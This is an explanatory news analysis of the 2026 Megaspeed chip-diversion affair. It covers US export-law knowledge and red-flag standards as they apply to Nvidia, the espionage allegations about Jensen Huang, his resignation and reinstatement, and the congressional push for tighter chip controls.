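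According to the same sources, White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick and his advisers to act since the fall of 2025. Kessler also heard repeated warnings at meetings of deputies and replied that the decision was Lutnick's. The sources said that Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts because he feared escalating the trade war with China. They also said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had overseen the drafting of a memo about Megaspeed, and that Lutnick had received it. Lutnick and Bessent had been rivals since both sought the Treasury job during Trump's transition, so people on either side have a motive to make the other look bad.

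Some of the public record fits the sources' explanation. Curi and Caputo checked the Federal Register, where BIS publishes its rules, and found that Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List in more than a year. A general pause suggests a policy toward China rather than special treatment for Megaspeed or Nvidia. Trump, who defended Lutnick, said of him on November 16, "He might have delayed it," according to Public Trust Tracker.

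Bessent also told CNBC that he was frustrated because Trump had made clear that China "should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s". This does not match the administration's policy, since Trump had allowed licensed sales of the H200 almost a year earlier. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory.

The effect of the delay is uncertain. A listing would have restricted every supplier of US-controlled technology, including resellers and server makers. But Nvidia had reportedly dropped Megaspeed in June 2025, before the earliest pressure on Lutnick that the sources describe. A listing that fall would therefore have come too late to stop most of Nvidia's direct sales.

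### The November listing

BIS filed the rule adding Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, hours after Nvidia's board brought Huang back as chief executive. The rule also added Apex and five companies connected with Megaspeed. Suppliers now need a license to send any of the seven companies items subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and license applications face a presumption of denial. The listing does not require Megaspeed to give up the chips it already has.

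The rule cites a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in the diversion of advanced chips. That wording covers future as well as past conduct, and the rule includes no finding that diversion took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local laws on shipments of advanced technology (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026)).

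The Justice Department was similarly conditional in the joint statement, promising to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". The statement also mentions seventeen people charged in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, so prosecutors do bring such cases when they think they can prove them. As of December 1, the Megaspeed case had no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker. Neither department has publicly identified a shipment of Megaspeed's chips that reached China.

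## What export law requires Nvidia to know about its customers

Even if Megaspeed did divert chips to China, Nvidia's liability would depend largely on what its staff knew or suspected when they made the sales. Export law forbids a seller to go ahead with a deal that it knows will lead to a violation, and it defines "knows" broadly, but it does not require the seller to guarantee where its products end up.

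### The definition of knowledge

Under the Export Administration Regulations, knowledge of a circumstance includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them. A seller that strongly suspects a buyer will ship servers on to China therefore can't protect itself by choosing not to ask.

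As worded, this tests what the seller was aware of, and a merely careless seller might pass. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a tougher version that would have added a "reasonable person" standard and replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not". The current text still uses "high probability", and BIS attaches no percentage to it.

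Section 764.2(e) of the regulations bars anyone from selling, transferring, financing or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with it, according to BIS. The ban applies to the item regardless of who buys it. The law firm Davis Polk notes that even a bank, which never handles the goods, can be liable if it finances a deal despite red flags.

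The rules are less clear about when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. Export Law Blog pointed out that neither the definition nor section 764.2 settles whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's. BIS holds that an employee's knowledge can count.

### Red flags and the duty to ask

Under the know-your-customer guidance in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, if there are no red flags, a seller may rely on what the customer tells it and has no general duty to "go behind" those statements. A red flag is an abnormal circumstance suggesting that the product may be headed for a forbidden use, user or destination.

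A seller that receives such a sign has to ask about the end use, the end user and the country of final destination. It may go ahead if the answers explain the problem. If they don't, it should drop the deal or give BIS the facts and wait. A seller that goes ahead anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" if a violation follows.

BIS gives 29 examples of red flags. Some are very general, such as a customer that has little or no business background or is reluctant to discuss how it will use the product. BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from mentioning a product's destination. The agency usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor.

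This supplement is guidance, and BIS states that it does not change or interpret the regulations. Missing a red flag is not a violation by itself, but it can become evidence of knowledge if the product ends up somewhere forbidden.

### The May 2025 guidance on AI chips and data centers

BIS added 11 red flags for AI chips on May 13, 2025. The law firm Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes them as part of a package that addressed sales to certain key markets while trying to crack down on diversion to China. If fewer sales need a license, sellers have to do more of the screening themselves.

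Several of the new signs in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describe a typical young cloud company:

- The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022.
- The seller cannot determine whether the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.
- The data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.
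- The cloud provider cannot affirm that its users are not based in China.

Almost any company founded during the AI boom would raise the red flag about earlier purchases, so a red flag has to be a reason to ask questions rather than refuse every sale.

BIS also advised sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it, and to get a signed certificate naming the end user. It calls it a best practice to visit the data center or send an independent auditor. It advised extra scrutiny for sites that can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers. Ten megawatts can power at most about 14,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are rated at about 700 watts each.

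In a policy statement issued the same day, BIS (2025) warned that selling chips to a cloud company may require a license, but only if the seller knows both that the company will train models for a party based in China or another embargoed country and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover sellers who knew only that the client was an ordinary Chinese technology company.

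Lawyers expected BIS to rely more on suspicion short of certainty, as the title of Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* indicates. Two months later, a trade lawyer and a consultant saw a new case against a semiconductor firm as a sign of that shift, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025).

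### Civil and criminal liability

A company can break export law without knowing it. Section 764.2(a) forbids any transaction contrary to the rules and does not mention the seller's state of mind. If a company exports a chip without a required license, BIS can bring a civil case even if the company believed it did not need one. To charge a company with acting with knowledge of a violation, BIS must also show that the company was aware of at least a high probability of one. Both kinds of case use the usual civil standard of proof, more likely than not. BIS can fine the company or issue a denial order, which cuts it off from controlled exports. A denial order would probably do Nvidia more damage than any fine.

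Criminal liability requires willfulness, as the law blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement explains. Broadly, this means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors must prove willfulness beyond a reasonable doubt, and a conviction can bring prison as well as fines.

In an older case, a federal judge sentenced an employee of the manufacturer Amplifier Research to 42 months in prison, according to Export Law Blog. BIS also brought a civil case against the company itself, charging that it acted with knowledge of the illegal exports.

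In another case, BIS concluded from another company's warning to Unisol that Unisol knew its camera sales were illegal. GW Thompson Law questioned whether the warning was enough to show knowledge, since BIS's charging letter did not establish that anyone at Unisol had read the warning.

### Server makers, cloud companies and their tenants

Nvidia often has no contract with the people who use its chips, because server makers and cloud companies stand in between. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that "along the path there are sources of leakages," according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

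Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, including to customers who might have links to China's military. Huang replied that it was difficult to know the end users "because obviously they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

That accurately describes Nvidia's contracts, but under the law a seller can have knowledge of any relevant circumstance, including what a stranger plans to do with the product. BIS tells sellers to ask about the end user when there are red flags, and in its 2025 guidance it asks for the end user's name and address when the customer is not the end user. It also recommends that customers pass the export requirements on to their own customers.

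How much this demands of Nvidia depends on the link in the chain:

- **Server makers** buy directly from Nvidia. A server maker that exports the finished machine has to get any license that the export needs. Nvidia is also liable if it supplies the chips knowing that the server maker will divert them, or if it helps with the violation.
- **Cloud companies** may buy from a server maker, but Nvidia can still ask who they are and inspect their sites. In Megaspeed's case the relationship was closer, since Nvidia had reviewed it as a prospective customer. Huang testified that he met the Megaspeed executive in late 2023 at a dinner Nvidia held for new cloud customers, according to Decoding Fox News.
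- **Tenants** are the hardest to check. Nvidia could generally rely on a cloud company's written assurance about them unless it had reason for doubt. Before November 2026, renting chips to a Chinese tenant was usually lawful anyway.

Huang's remark therefore fits Megaspeed's tenants much better than Megaspeed itself.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, made a similar argument to House investigators on December 2. He compared Nvidia's chips to Dell laptops and Toyota trucks, whose makers cannot say where each one is, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). He is partly right, because the rules described here do not require Nvidia to track every chip after a sale, but the know-your-customer duties apply mainly before the sale, when Nvidia can still refuse it.

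### Megaspeed's red flags

Megaspeed acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023 on, including more than 136,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. The first reports put its purchases at $2 billion.

Teter's interview also covered Nvidia's vetting of Megaspeed. A committee aide said that the company had no reported revenue at the time and that its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier. Teter answered that "the diligence process did not find any red flags".

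| Reported fact about Megaspeed | Closest warning sign from BIS | Date of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| No reported revenue when Nvidia reviewed it | The customer has little or no business background | Before 2023 |
| New in 2023, then bought more than 136,000 chips | No advanced AI chips before October 2022; sites above 10 megawatts need extra scrutiny | May 2025 |
| Split off from a Chinese game company; ownership passed to an apparent shell company | The seller cannot determine where the ultimate parent is based | May 2025 |
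| Reported billion-dollar prepayments for computing power, in a case that also involves an Alibaba subsidiary | The cloud provider cannot affirm that its users are not based in China | May 2025 |
| Refused Nvidia access to its Malaysian sites | The customer is reluctant to give information about end use | Before 2023 |

Teter said the review found no red flags, which is hard to reconcile with the missing revenue. Little business background is a red flag, and missing revenue is close to a textbook example of it. There could be an innocent explanation, since Huang said almost all the executives at the 2023 dinner worked for young companies, and a new cloud company has to buy chips before it can earn anything. That would explain the red flag, but not why Teter said the review found none.

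Most of the other warnings date from May 2025, about two years after Megaspeed became a customer and a month before Nvidia stopped selling to it, so they can't show what Nvidia should have recognized in 2023. Ownership is a partial exception, because from October 2023 the sale needed a license if the buyer had a Chinese parent. Huang testified that he remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner. It is also unclear whether Nvidia knew about the prepayments.

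### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A prosecutor would first need an underlying violation, such as a shipment that reached China without a license. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that Megaspeed's chips were "reportedly" turning up in a data center project in Shanghai. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A prosecutor would lose most of the case if every chip is still where it should be.

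The prosecutor would also have to show that, before a sale, someone at Nvidia was aware of a high probability that the chips would be diverted. Anything Nvidia learned after a sale would not count for that sale. A criminal case would also require willfulness.

A civil case over Megaspeed's ownership would be easier to prove, because if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent company, the unlicensed exports would be illegal regardless of what the exporter knew. The exporter might have been a server maker rather than Nvidia.

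Prosecutors have a more direct case against people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California server maker that uses Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 they charged three people, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, and one of them pleaded guilty. Because the three are accused of taking part in the diversion themselves, prosecutors don't have to infer knowledge from a supplier's poor vetting. Teter called Super Micro a "great, great American OEM" (original equipment manufacturer). Huang testified that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

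### Did Nvidia meet its duties or avoid learning?

In Nvidia's favor, it reviewed Megaspeed, visited some of its sites and stopped selling to it. Teter said he ordered the cutoff because Megaspeed had refused Nvidia access to its Malaysian facilities for compliance checks. Nvidia did not tell the government about the cutoff, but BIS guidance advises a seller whose concern remains to either drop the deal or go to BIS. Teter also said nobody had raised a concern about diversion and that he did not know of any "even today". A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The department did subpoena the company, but as a witness, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*.

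In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them or would do so. That statement covers only customers Nvidia believed were diverters, while the law also covers a seller who was aware of a high probability of diversion without quite believing it.

The case that Nvidia avoided learning about Megaspeed rests mostly on how little it knew about such a large customer. Huang told senators that Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed affiliates it had discovered through recent news reports. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, said the executives' testimony gave the impression that nobody was in charge of export controls at Nvidia. This could matter legally because BIS says failing to get information to responsible senior officials could count as self-blinding.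 Nvidia has since created new compliance posts.

Teter said he told Huang about the cutoff "right away", but Huang testified that he was not immediately aware of it. The discrepancy affects Huang's credibility more than Nvidia's liability, since Teter, the company's top lawyer, knew either way.

The public evidence so far points to weak vetting more than to deliberate ignorance. Nvidia asked for access to Megaspeed's sites and acted when Megaspeed refused, which a company trying to stay ignorant would be unlikely to do.

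The sales after the cutoff could be harder to defend. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off, as reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records, and Nvidia had judged the company too risky to supply. No public evidence shows that Nvidia knew an intermediary was supplying Megaspeed, but if it did know and kept selling to that intermediary, it could hardly claim to have seen no red flags.

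## The allegations about Jensen Huang, his resignation and his return

The espionage allegation concerns the Megaspeed executive whom Huang says he met at a customer dinner in late 2023. It is separate from the question of where Megaspeed's chips went. Evidence that the company employed a spy would not prove that it diverted chips, or vice versa.

### What US officials reportedly concluded

The New York Times reported on October 29, 2026 that American officials were already examining whether the executive had steered Nvidia chips to China when they concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Surveillance of her then revealed a close relationship with Huang, according to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026). *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Revell, 2026) reports that the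 two met several times during that surveillance.

An intelligence asset is a person who gives an intelligence service information or help. Most assets are not officers of the service, and some act under pressure or don't fully understand whom they are helping. An asset is therefore not necessarily a trained spy.

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *Nvidia CEO under growing scrutiny amid reported ties to Chinese spy* how the claims became more specific over the next eight days. On October 31, The Wall Street Journal reported that authorities in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan all had reason to believe she might be a spy. On November 6, the Times and the Financial Times reported that top Chinese intelligence officials had recruited her specifically to spy on Huang. Her alleged goal was to persuade him to lobby US officials to allow chip exports to China. The Financial Times also reported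 that the relationship was romantic. Beijing has denied using her to spy on Huang.

The public evidence for all this is thin. Surveillance of meetings can show that two people are close, but not whom one of them works for. Contacts with an intelligence service would be better evidence. The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang heads to Congress as spy scandal raises security questions* (2026) links to a report that the US tracked the woman's contacts with a Chinese spy agency during the affair, but officials have not published what those contacts contained. Three governments reportedly agree, which adds some support, but less if they relied on the same intelligence.

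The claim about her goal is the most important one for export policy, and the hardest to test. Huang did lobby for chip sales to China, but he had his own reasons. Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars in Chinese sales, and in May 2023, months before the dinner, he told the Financial Times that the fight over chips could do enormous damage to American technology companies. Beijing's conduct also fits the alleged plan poorly, since Chinese officials kept the H200 out of the country in January 2026, just after Huang had won permission to sell it. Chinese intelligence might still have wanted China to have the option of buying the chips, even though other parts of the government then declined to use it. A source close to Huang would also have been valuable because he had direct access to Trump.

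### What Huang admits and denies

Huang initially responded by telling Bloomberg News that his ties to Megaspeed were routine, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). Nvidia repeatedly denied that the woman was more than a typical business contact and insisted that nobody would have shared sensitive information with her.

On November 8 Huang sent employees an email, which the company published as Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*. "I was unfaithful to my wife," he wrote, adding that there was no excuse for it. He did not name anyone, but news organizations took the email as an admission of the affair with the Megaspeed executive. On the espionage allegation he said only that he supported the board's investigation, would cooperate with it and was committed to protecting Nvidia and national security.

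Huang denies that he passed on confidential information, that he knew officials suspected the woman of spying, and that anyone briefed him about her. His admission makes these denials harder to accept on his word alone because it contradicted half of what Nvidia had been saying about the relationship, though it doesn't show that the other half was false. He may have known about the export inquiry but not the spying allegation, since Nvidia would not have learned from the investigators' request for sales records what intelligence officials thought of Megaspeed's chief executive.

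Any information he gave her could also matter legally, because export controls cover technology as well as goods. BIS generally treats the release of controlled technical information to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country. If Huang had described controlled details of a chip design to her, he could have needed a license. Those rules usually wouldn't cover talk about his customers, plans or meetings with Trump, though it could be useful to Beijing and could breach his duties to Nvidia.

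Trump said that the FBI was looking into the matter, but did not make clear whether its subject was Huang, the woman or Megaspeed. In early December, the Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That statement carries some weight because the FBI is part of the department, but the woman could still have been an asset, since being the target of a foreign intelligence service is not a crime.

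| Claim | Who asserts or denies it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huang had an affair | Huang admits it | His email of November 8 |
| The woman was a Chinese intelligence asset | Unnamed US officials assert it; Beijing denies spying on Huang through her | Press accounts of surveillance and of contacts with a spy agency |
| Chinese intelligence recruited her to target Huang | Unnamed sources assert it; Beijing denies it | Two newspaper reports on the same day |
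| Huang knew officials suspected her | Huang denies it | None |
| Huang gave her confidential information | Huang and Nvidia deny it | None |
| She changed what Huang told US officials | Unnamed sources describe this as her goal | None that she succeeded |

### Whether anyone warned him

In a defensive briefing, the FBI or another agency warns someone that a foreign intelligence service is targeting them. Officials usually tell the person enough to take precautions, but not how they found out. They can brief executives as well as politicians. Axios reported in 2020 that the FBI had briefed a California congressman around 2015 about a suspected Chinese operative who had helped raise money for his campaign, and that he then cut off contact with her.

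Investigators can have good reasons to delay such a warning. The target might tell the suspected agent, who could destroy evidence or leave the country, and investigators might lose their surveillance. They might also want to learn first whether the target is a victim or a willing participant. All of these reasons could have applied to Huang, who was close to the woman and whose company was a source of evidence in the Megaspeed inquiry.

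Officials gave Trump intelligence about the relationship in May, before he traveled to Beijing, according to Times reporting summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump knew about China spying on Nvidia before Beijing trip*. He took no action because he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's chip sales and complicating trade with China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot'* (2026). Esposito (2026) wrote in *Trump's Billionaire Pal Targeted in Mystery Woman Spy Plot* that Trump did not tell Huang what officials had found.

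That account supports Huang's claim that nobody briefed him, which makes it the best supported of his three denials. If he had been warned and continued the relationship, he would have knowingly accepted a risk to his company and the country. His conduct looks more like poor judgment if nobody warned him. More of the responsibility then falls on the government, which apparently left the head of the most important AI chip company exposed for more than five months after the president learned of the danger.

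Trump approved H200 sales five months before the reported briefing, so the intelligence could not have affected that decision, but it could have given him a reason to reconsider it.

### The investigation and the resignation

Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation on November 8, the day of Huang's email. The board said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or Nvidia's secrets had been compromised, and expressed confidence in Huang. A committee of independent directors, who are not part of Nvidia's management, would oversee the investigation. Two days later, the committee retained Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

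The board's confidence in Huang lasted three days. The Times reported a second relationship, this time with an Nvidia executive, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the board was preparing to remove him. The board accepted his resignation on November 11, according to the securities filing cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). Nvidia announced the resignation the next day without giving a reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip design software company Synopsys, became the first chair in Nvidia's history.

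On November 17, Jones told investors that Huang had resigned voluntarily "after disclosure of personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct", according to Hanson's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*. The board may still have pressured him, since executives often resign when they learn they are about to be dismissed. The stated reason is more informative. A chief executive has power over the pay and career of everyone at the company, so a relationship with a subordinate raises problems unrelated to China. The resignation is therefore not evidence that the directors believed the espionage allegation.

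Nvidia's shares fell 12 to 14 percent at the opening on November 12 but were down only about 4 percent by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). The company's market value dropped below $4 trillion. It lost roughly $1 trillion in the days after the resignation, according to Lau and colleagues. If a 14 percent fall took Nvidia just below $4 trillion, it had been worth about $4.6 trillion, and the $1 trillion loss was more than a fifth of that.

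The Chinese market can explain little of that loss. On November 17 Nvidia reported record revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October. Licensed sales to China made up only about 2 percent of it. Investors seem to have worried mainly about losing Huang, who had run the company for 33 years, and about what the investigations might find. But the $1 trillion also reflects any other news that moved the shares that week.

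### The campaign for his return

On the morning of November 17, Huang apologized on X for "serious mistakes" in his personal life and said he would be honored to return if the board decided it was best for the company and the country. Trump and Elon Musk were among those who wanted him back, and a petition was gathering support, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026).

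Jones turned him down within hours. At the start of Nvidia's earnings call, he said the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. The board had hired the search firm Heidrick & Struggles to find a permanent successor. Jones defended its handling of the transition, saying it had "acted deliberately", as The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026) reported. He refused to take questions about the resignation or the investigation, and none of the eight analysts on the call asked about Huang by name.

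Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate Huang, according to Lau and colleagues. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him on November 23, six days after Jones's refusal. Trump called it the "correct and proper decision", according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

In its announcement, Nvidia said the directors had spoken several times with Huang and were satisfied with his candor. The company said they had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and on that basis were confident that his return posed no national security risk. Nvidia did not identify the officials or describe what they had told the board.

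That assurance is more credible if it came from counterintelligence officials who had seen the surveillance and could judge the risk well. If it came from the White House, the board was relying on the people who were lobbying it. Trump also had reasons to want Huang back that had little to do with security, since Nvidia's sales were supporting the stock market and the government collected a tariff on H200s bound for China.

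Nobody has shown that Trump or Vance threatened the directors or promised them anything. They may not have needed to, because Nvidia depends on the administration for its export licenses and the Justice Department was investigating one of its largest customers. The fall in the share price also gave the board an ordinary business reason to change its mind, and the public record does not show which consideration mattered more.

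### The criticism of the board

Nvidia's directors also came under scrutiny after they reinstated Huang (Oneindia, *Nvidia Board Joins Jensen Huang Under Scrutiny After Reinstating Embattled CEO*, 2026). Corporate governance experts and lawmakers said the board had acted before enough was known about his relationships, according to The Business Times.

The timing supports them, because Kim's firm had been at work for less than two weeks when Huang returned and had not finished its investigation. Its investigators may now have to question people who work for the man they are investigating. They will also report to directors who have publicly declared "every confidence" in him. If the investigators find something damaging, the directors would have to admit they reinstated him too soon.

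The board says Huang's return does not end the investigation, which "will proceed to conclusion" with his cooperation. It also says bringing him back was in the interest of stockholders, employees, partners and customers. Directors do have to weigh the harm of leaving a company without its founder, and they can still remove him if the investigators find cause, but this does not explain why they could not wait for the findings. Kress was already running the company, and on November 17 Jones had expressed full confidence in her.

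The board kept some new limits on Huang's authority. Jones remains chair, and Nvidia is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee. On November 17, Nvidia had also created a committee of three directors, led by Suzanne Nora Johnson, to oversee national security and export controls. It must meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. Nvidia's existing national security and trade compliance teams report to this committee, but also to the chief executive for daily operations. Kress was chief executive when Nvidia announced this arrangement. Unless the company has changed it, the teams now report to Huang for daily operations.

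## The November election and the change of mood in Congress

Huang admitted the affair five days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the election of November 3, 2026. From January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues.

Republicans control both chambers and their committees until the new Congress convenes in January. Bills that have not become law by then expire, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. The outgoing Congress therefore has about two months after the election to act on chip exports.

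The new majorities are large, but Democrats will still need Republican votes for most bills. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, four more than Democrats will have. Overriding a veto by Trump takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, the 259 House Democrats would need 31 Republicans to join them, and Senate Democrats would need 11.

### What the exit poll measured

More than half of voters said AI and data centers were a major factor in their choice, according to an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite. They conclude that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" to address AI policy. That may be right for AI in general, but the poll is very weak evidence of what voters think about selling chips to China.

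The result combines AI with data centers, which many voters know as a local issue of electricity prices and land. The total would therefore include both people who wanted to keep a data center out of town and people who feared losing a job to AI. The figure also measures how much the subject mattered to voters, but not what they wanted done about it. As in any exit poll, voters can say that several issues weighed heavily and still have chosen a candidate mainly by party.

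Chip exports gave voters little reason to prefer one party, because Democrats and Republicans sponsored the same bills. The scandal also cannot have changed many votes. The first report appeared five days before the election, when many people had already voted, and the reports that Chinese intelligence had recruited the woman to target Huang appeared after the election.

### Schumer, Warren and Banks, and Johnson

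In a Senate floor speech on November 10, Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress to move quickly on the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would limit chip sales, require checks on where chips are and restrict exports of chipmaking machines. He also demanded an immediate briefing for the intelligence committees of both chambers on alleged Chinese efforts to obtain information from Nvidia and other American AI companies. IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) quotes him asking for "a full accounting for Trump's failure to address foreign espionage".

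The bills have sponsors in both parties, but Schumer spent much of his remarks attacking Trump. He said the president should be protecting America rather than China or his friend, according to 星島日報's *「保護美國不是保護朋友」 舒默斥特朗普處理黃仁勳事件失職* (2026), a Chinese-language version of a Reuters story. He pointed out that Trump had invited Huang on his trip to Beijing and accepted $25 million from Nvidia for the White House ballroom.

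Schumer also cited reports that Trump had learned of the relationship a year earlier and done nothing. The Times had reported that Trump was briefed in May 2026, after he approved H200 sales. If the earlier date is right, Trump approved the sales despite a warning about the man lobbying him to allow them.

Shortly before Schumer spoke, Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who sits with her on the Senate Banking Committee, had issued a joint statement. They said they had urged the Commerce Department in March to reconsider Nvidia's licenses for China and conduct a full national security review. Since then, they said, Nvidia had received approval to export hundreds of thousands of chips, including to companies with reported ties to the Chinese military. Records that Brian Mast released nine days after Schumer's speech confirmed that the approvals were on that scale.

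Warren and Banks wanted Commerce to take "immediate action to close export control loopholes" alongside the efforts in Congress. BIS could act faster than Congress but could reverse itself just as quickly.

On November 12, the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, told reporters that he favored limiting chip exports to China and saw "a developing consensus in Congress" for doing so (Morgan 2026, *Speaker Johnson says Congress developing consensus on limiting chip exports to China*). Reuters paraphrased this slightly more strongly as a "growing consensus". Johnson said of the recent news, "I think it might change a few minds around here," so he evidently thought some members still needed persuading.

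The speaker has great influence over which bills reach the House floor, so Johnson's support mattered more than an ordinary member's. But he did not promise a vote or name a bill.

Lawmakers were pushing at least four bills that week, according to AsiaOne's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The fourth was the Remote Access Security Act, which would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. A Senate aide said Republicans were keen to put new chip restrictions in the defense bill. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, expected Huang's departure to weaken Nvidia's influence and give the legislation more momentum, but Huang was back eleven days later.

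Some of the criticism mixed up separate parts of the affair. Senator Jack Reed is the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which helps write the defense bill. His *Reed Statement on NVIDIA CEO Resignation* (2026) criticizes the administration for letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, then mentions reports that "these chips were diverted" through intermediaries with ties to Chinese intelligence. But the diversion allegations chiefly concern Megaspeed, which bought its chips in Southeast Asia, mostly before Trump allowed H200 sales. Tighter licensing for China would not have stopped those purchases.

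### Who supported controls before October 29

Schumer, Warren and Banks had taken their positions before the scandal. The day after Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, Schumer told the Senate that the president was "just selling out America for his own ego" (Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*). He later introduced the MATCH Act with Democrat Andy Kim and Republicans Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Jim Risch of Idaho (Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*).

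Senators from both parties had already tried to stop such sales by law. On December 4, 2025, four days before Trump's announcement, they unveiled the Secure and Feasible Exports Act. It would have ordered Commerce to halt, for at least 30 months, licenses for chips more powerful than those already approved for China, Russia and other adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025).

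Tom Cotton of Arkansas, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had already called for stricter controls and introduced a bill against chip diversion. In November he wrote that he had warned the administration "from the start" about smuggling and remote access, and that Megaspeed was "just the tip of the iceberg", as Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported. Mast had also criticized the H200 rule in January.

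Many Republicans had been reluctant to act on such views if it meant opposing Trump. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (September 2025) described members who worried about China but had mostly not challenged the president over Nvidia's and AMD's sales there. Huang also dined privately with Republican senators in the summer of 2026, after declining to testify at a Senate Banking hearing on AI where Democrats could have questioned him, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*. Warren asked whether he had been lobbying them to kill the chip bills.

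### The Republicans who joined

Huang's return on November 23 angered Congress further, partly because of Trump's role in it. Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026). Schumer wrote on X that Trump had "learned nothing from his resounding election defeat", according to Ya Libnan's *Schumer puts Nvidia, Trump on notice after Huang reinstatement* (2026), a repost of an Axios story. In the same X post, Schumer promised to keep working with Republicans on chip controls.

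Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, told Politico that even if his party's interest faded, Warren and several Republicans on the committee would "put the screws to these people", Talking Points Memo reported. He called her "Chairman Elizabeth Warren", and she is in line to become chair when Democrats take over in January. John Kennedy of Louisiana, another Republican, wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about how his department had enforced the export rules, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026).

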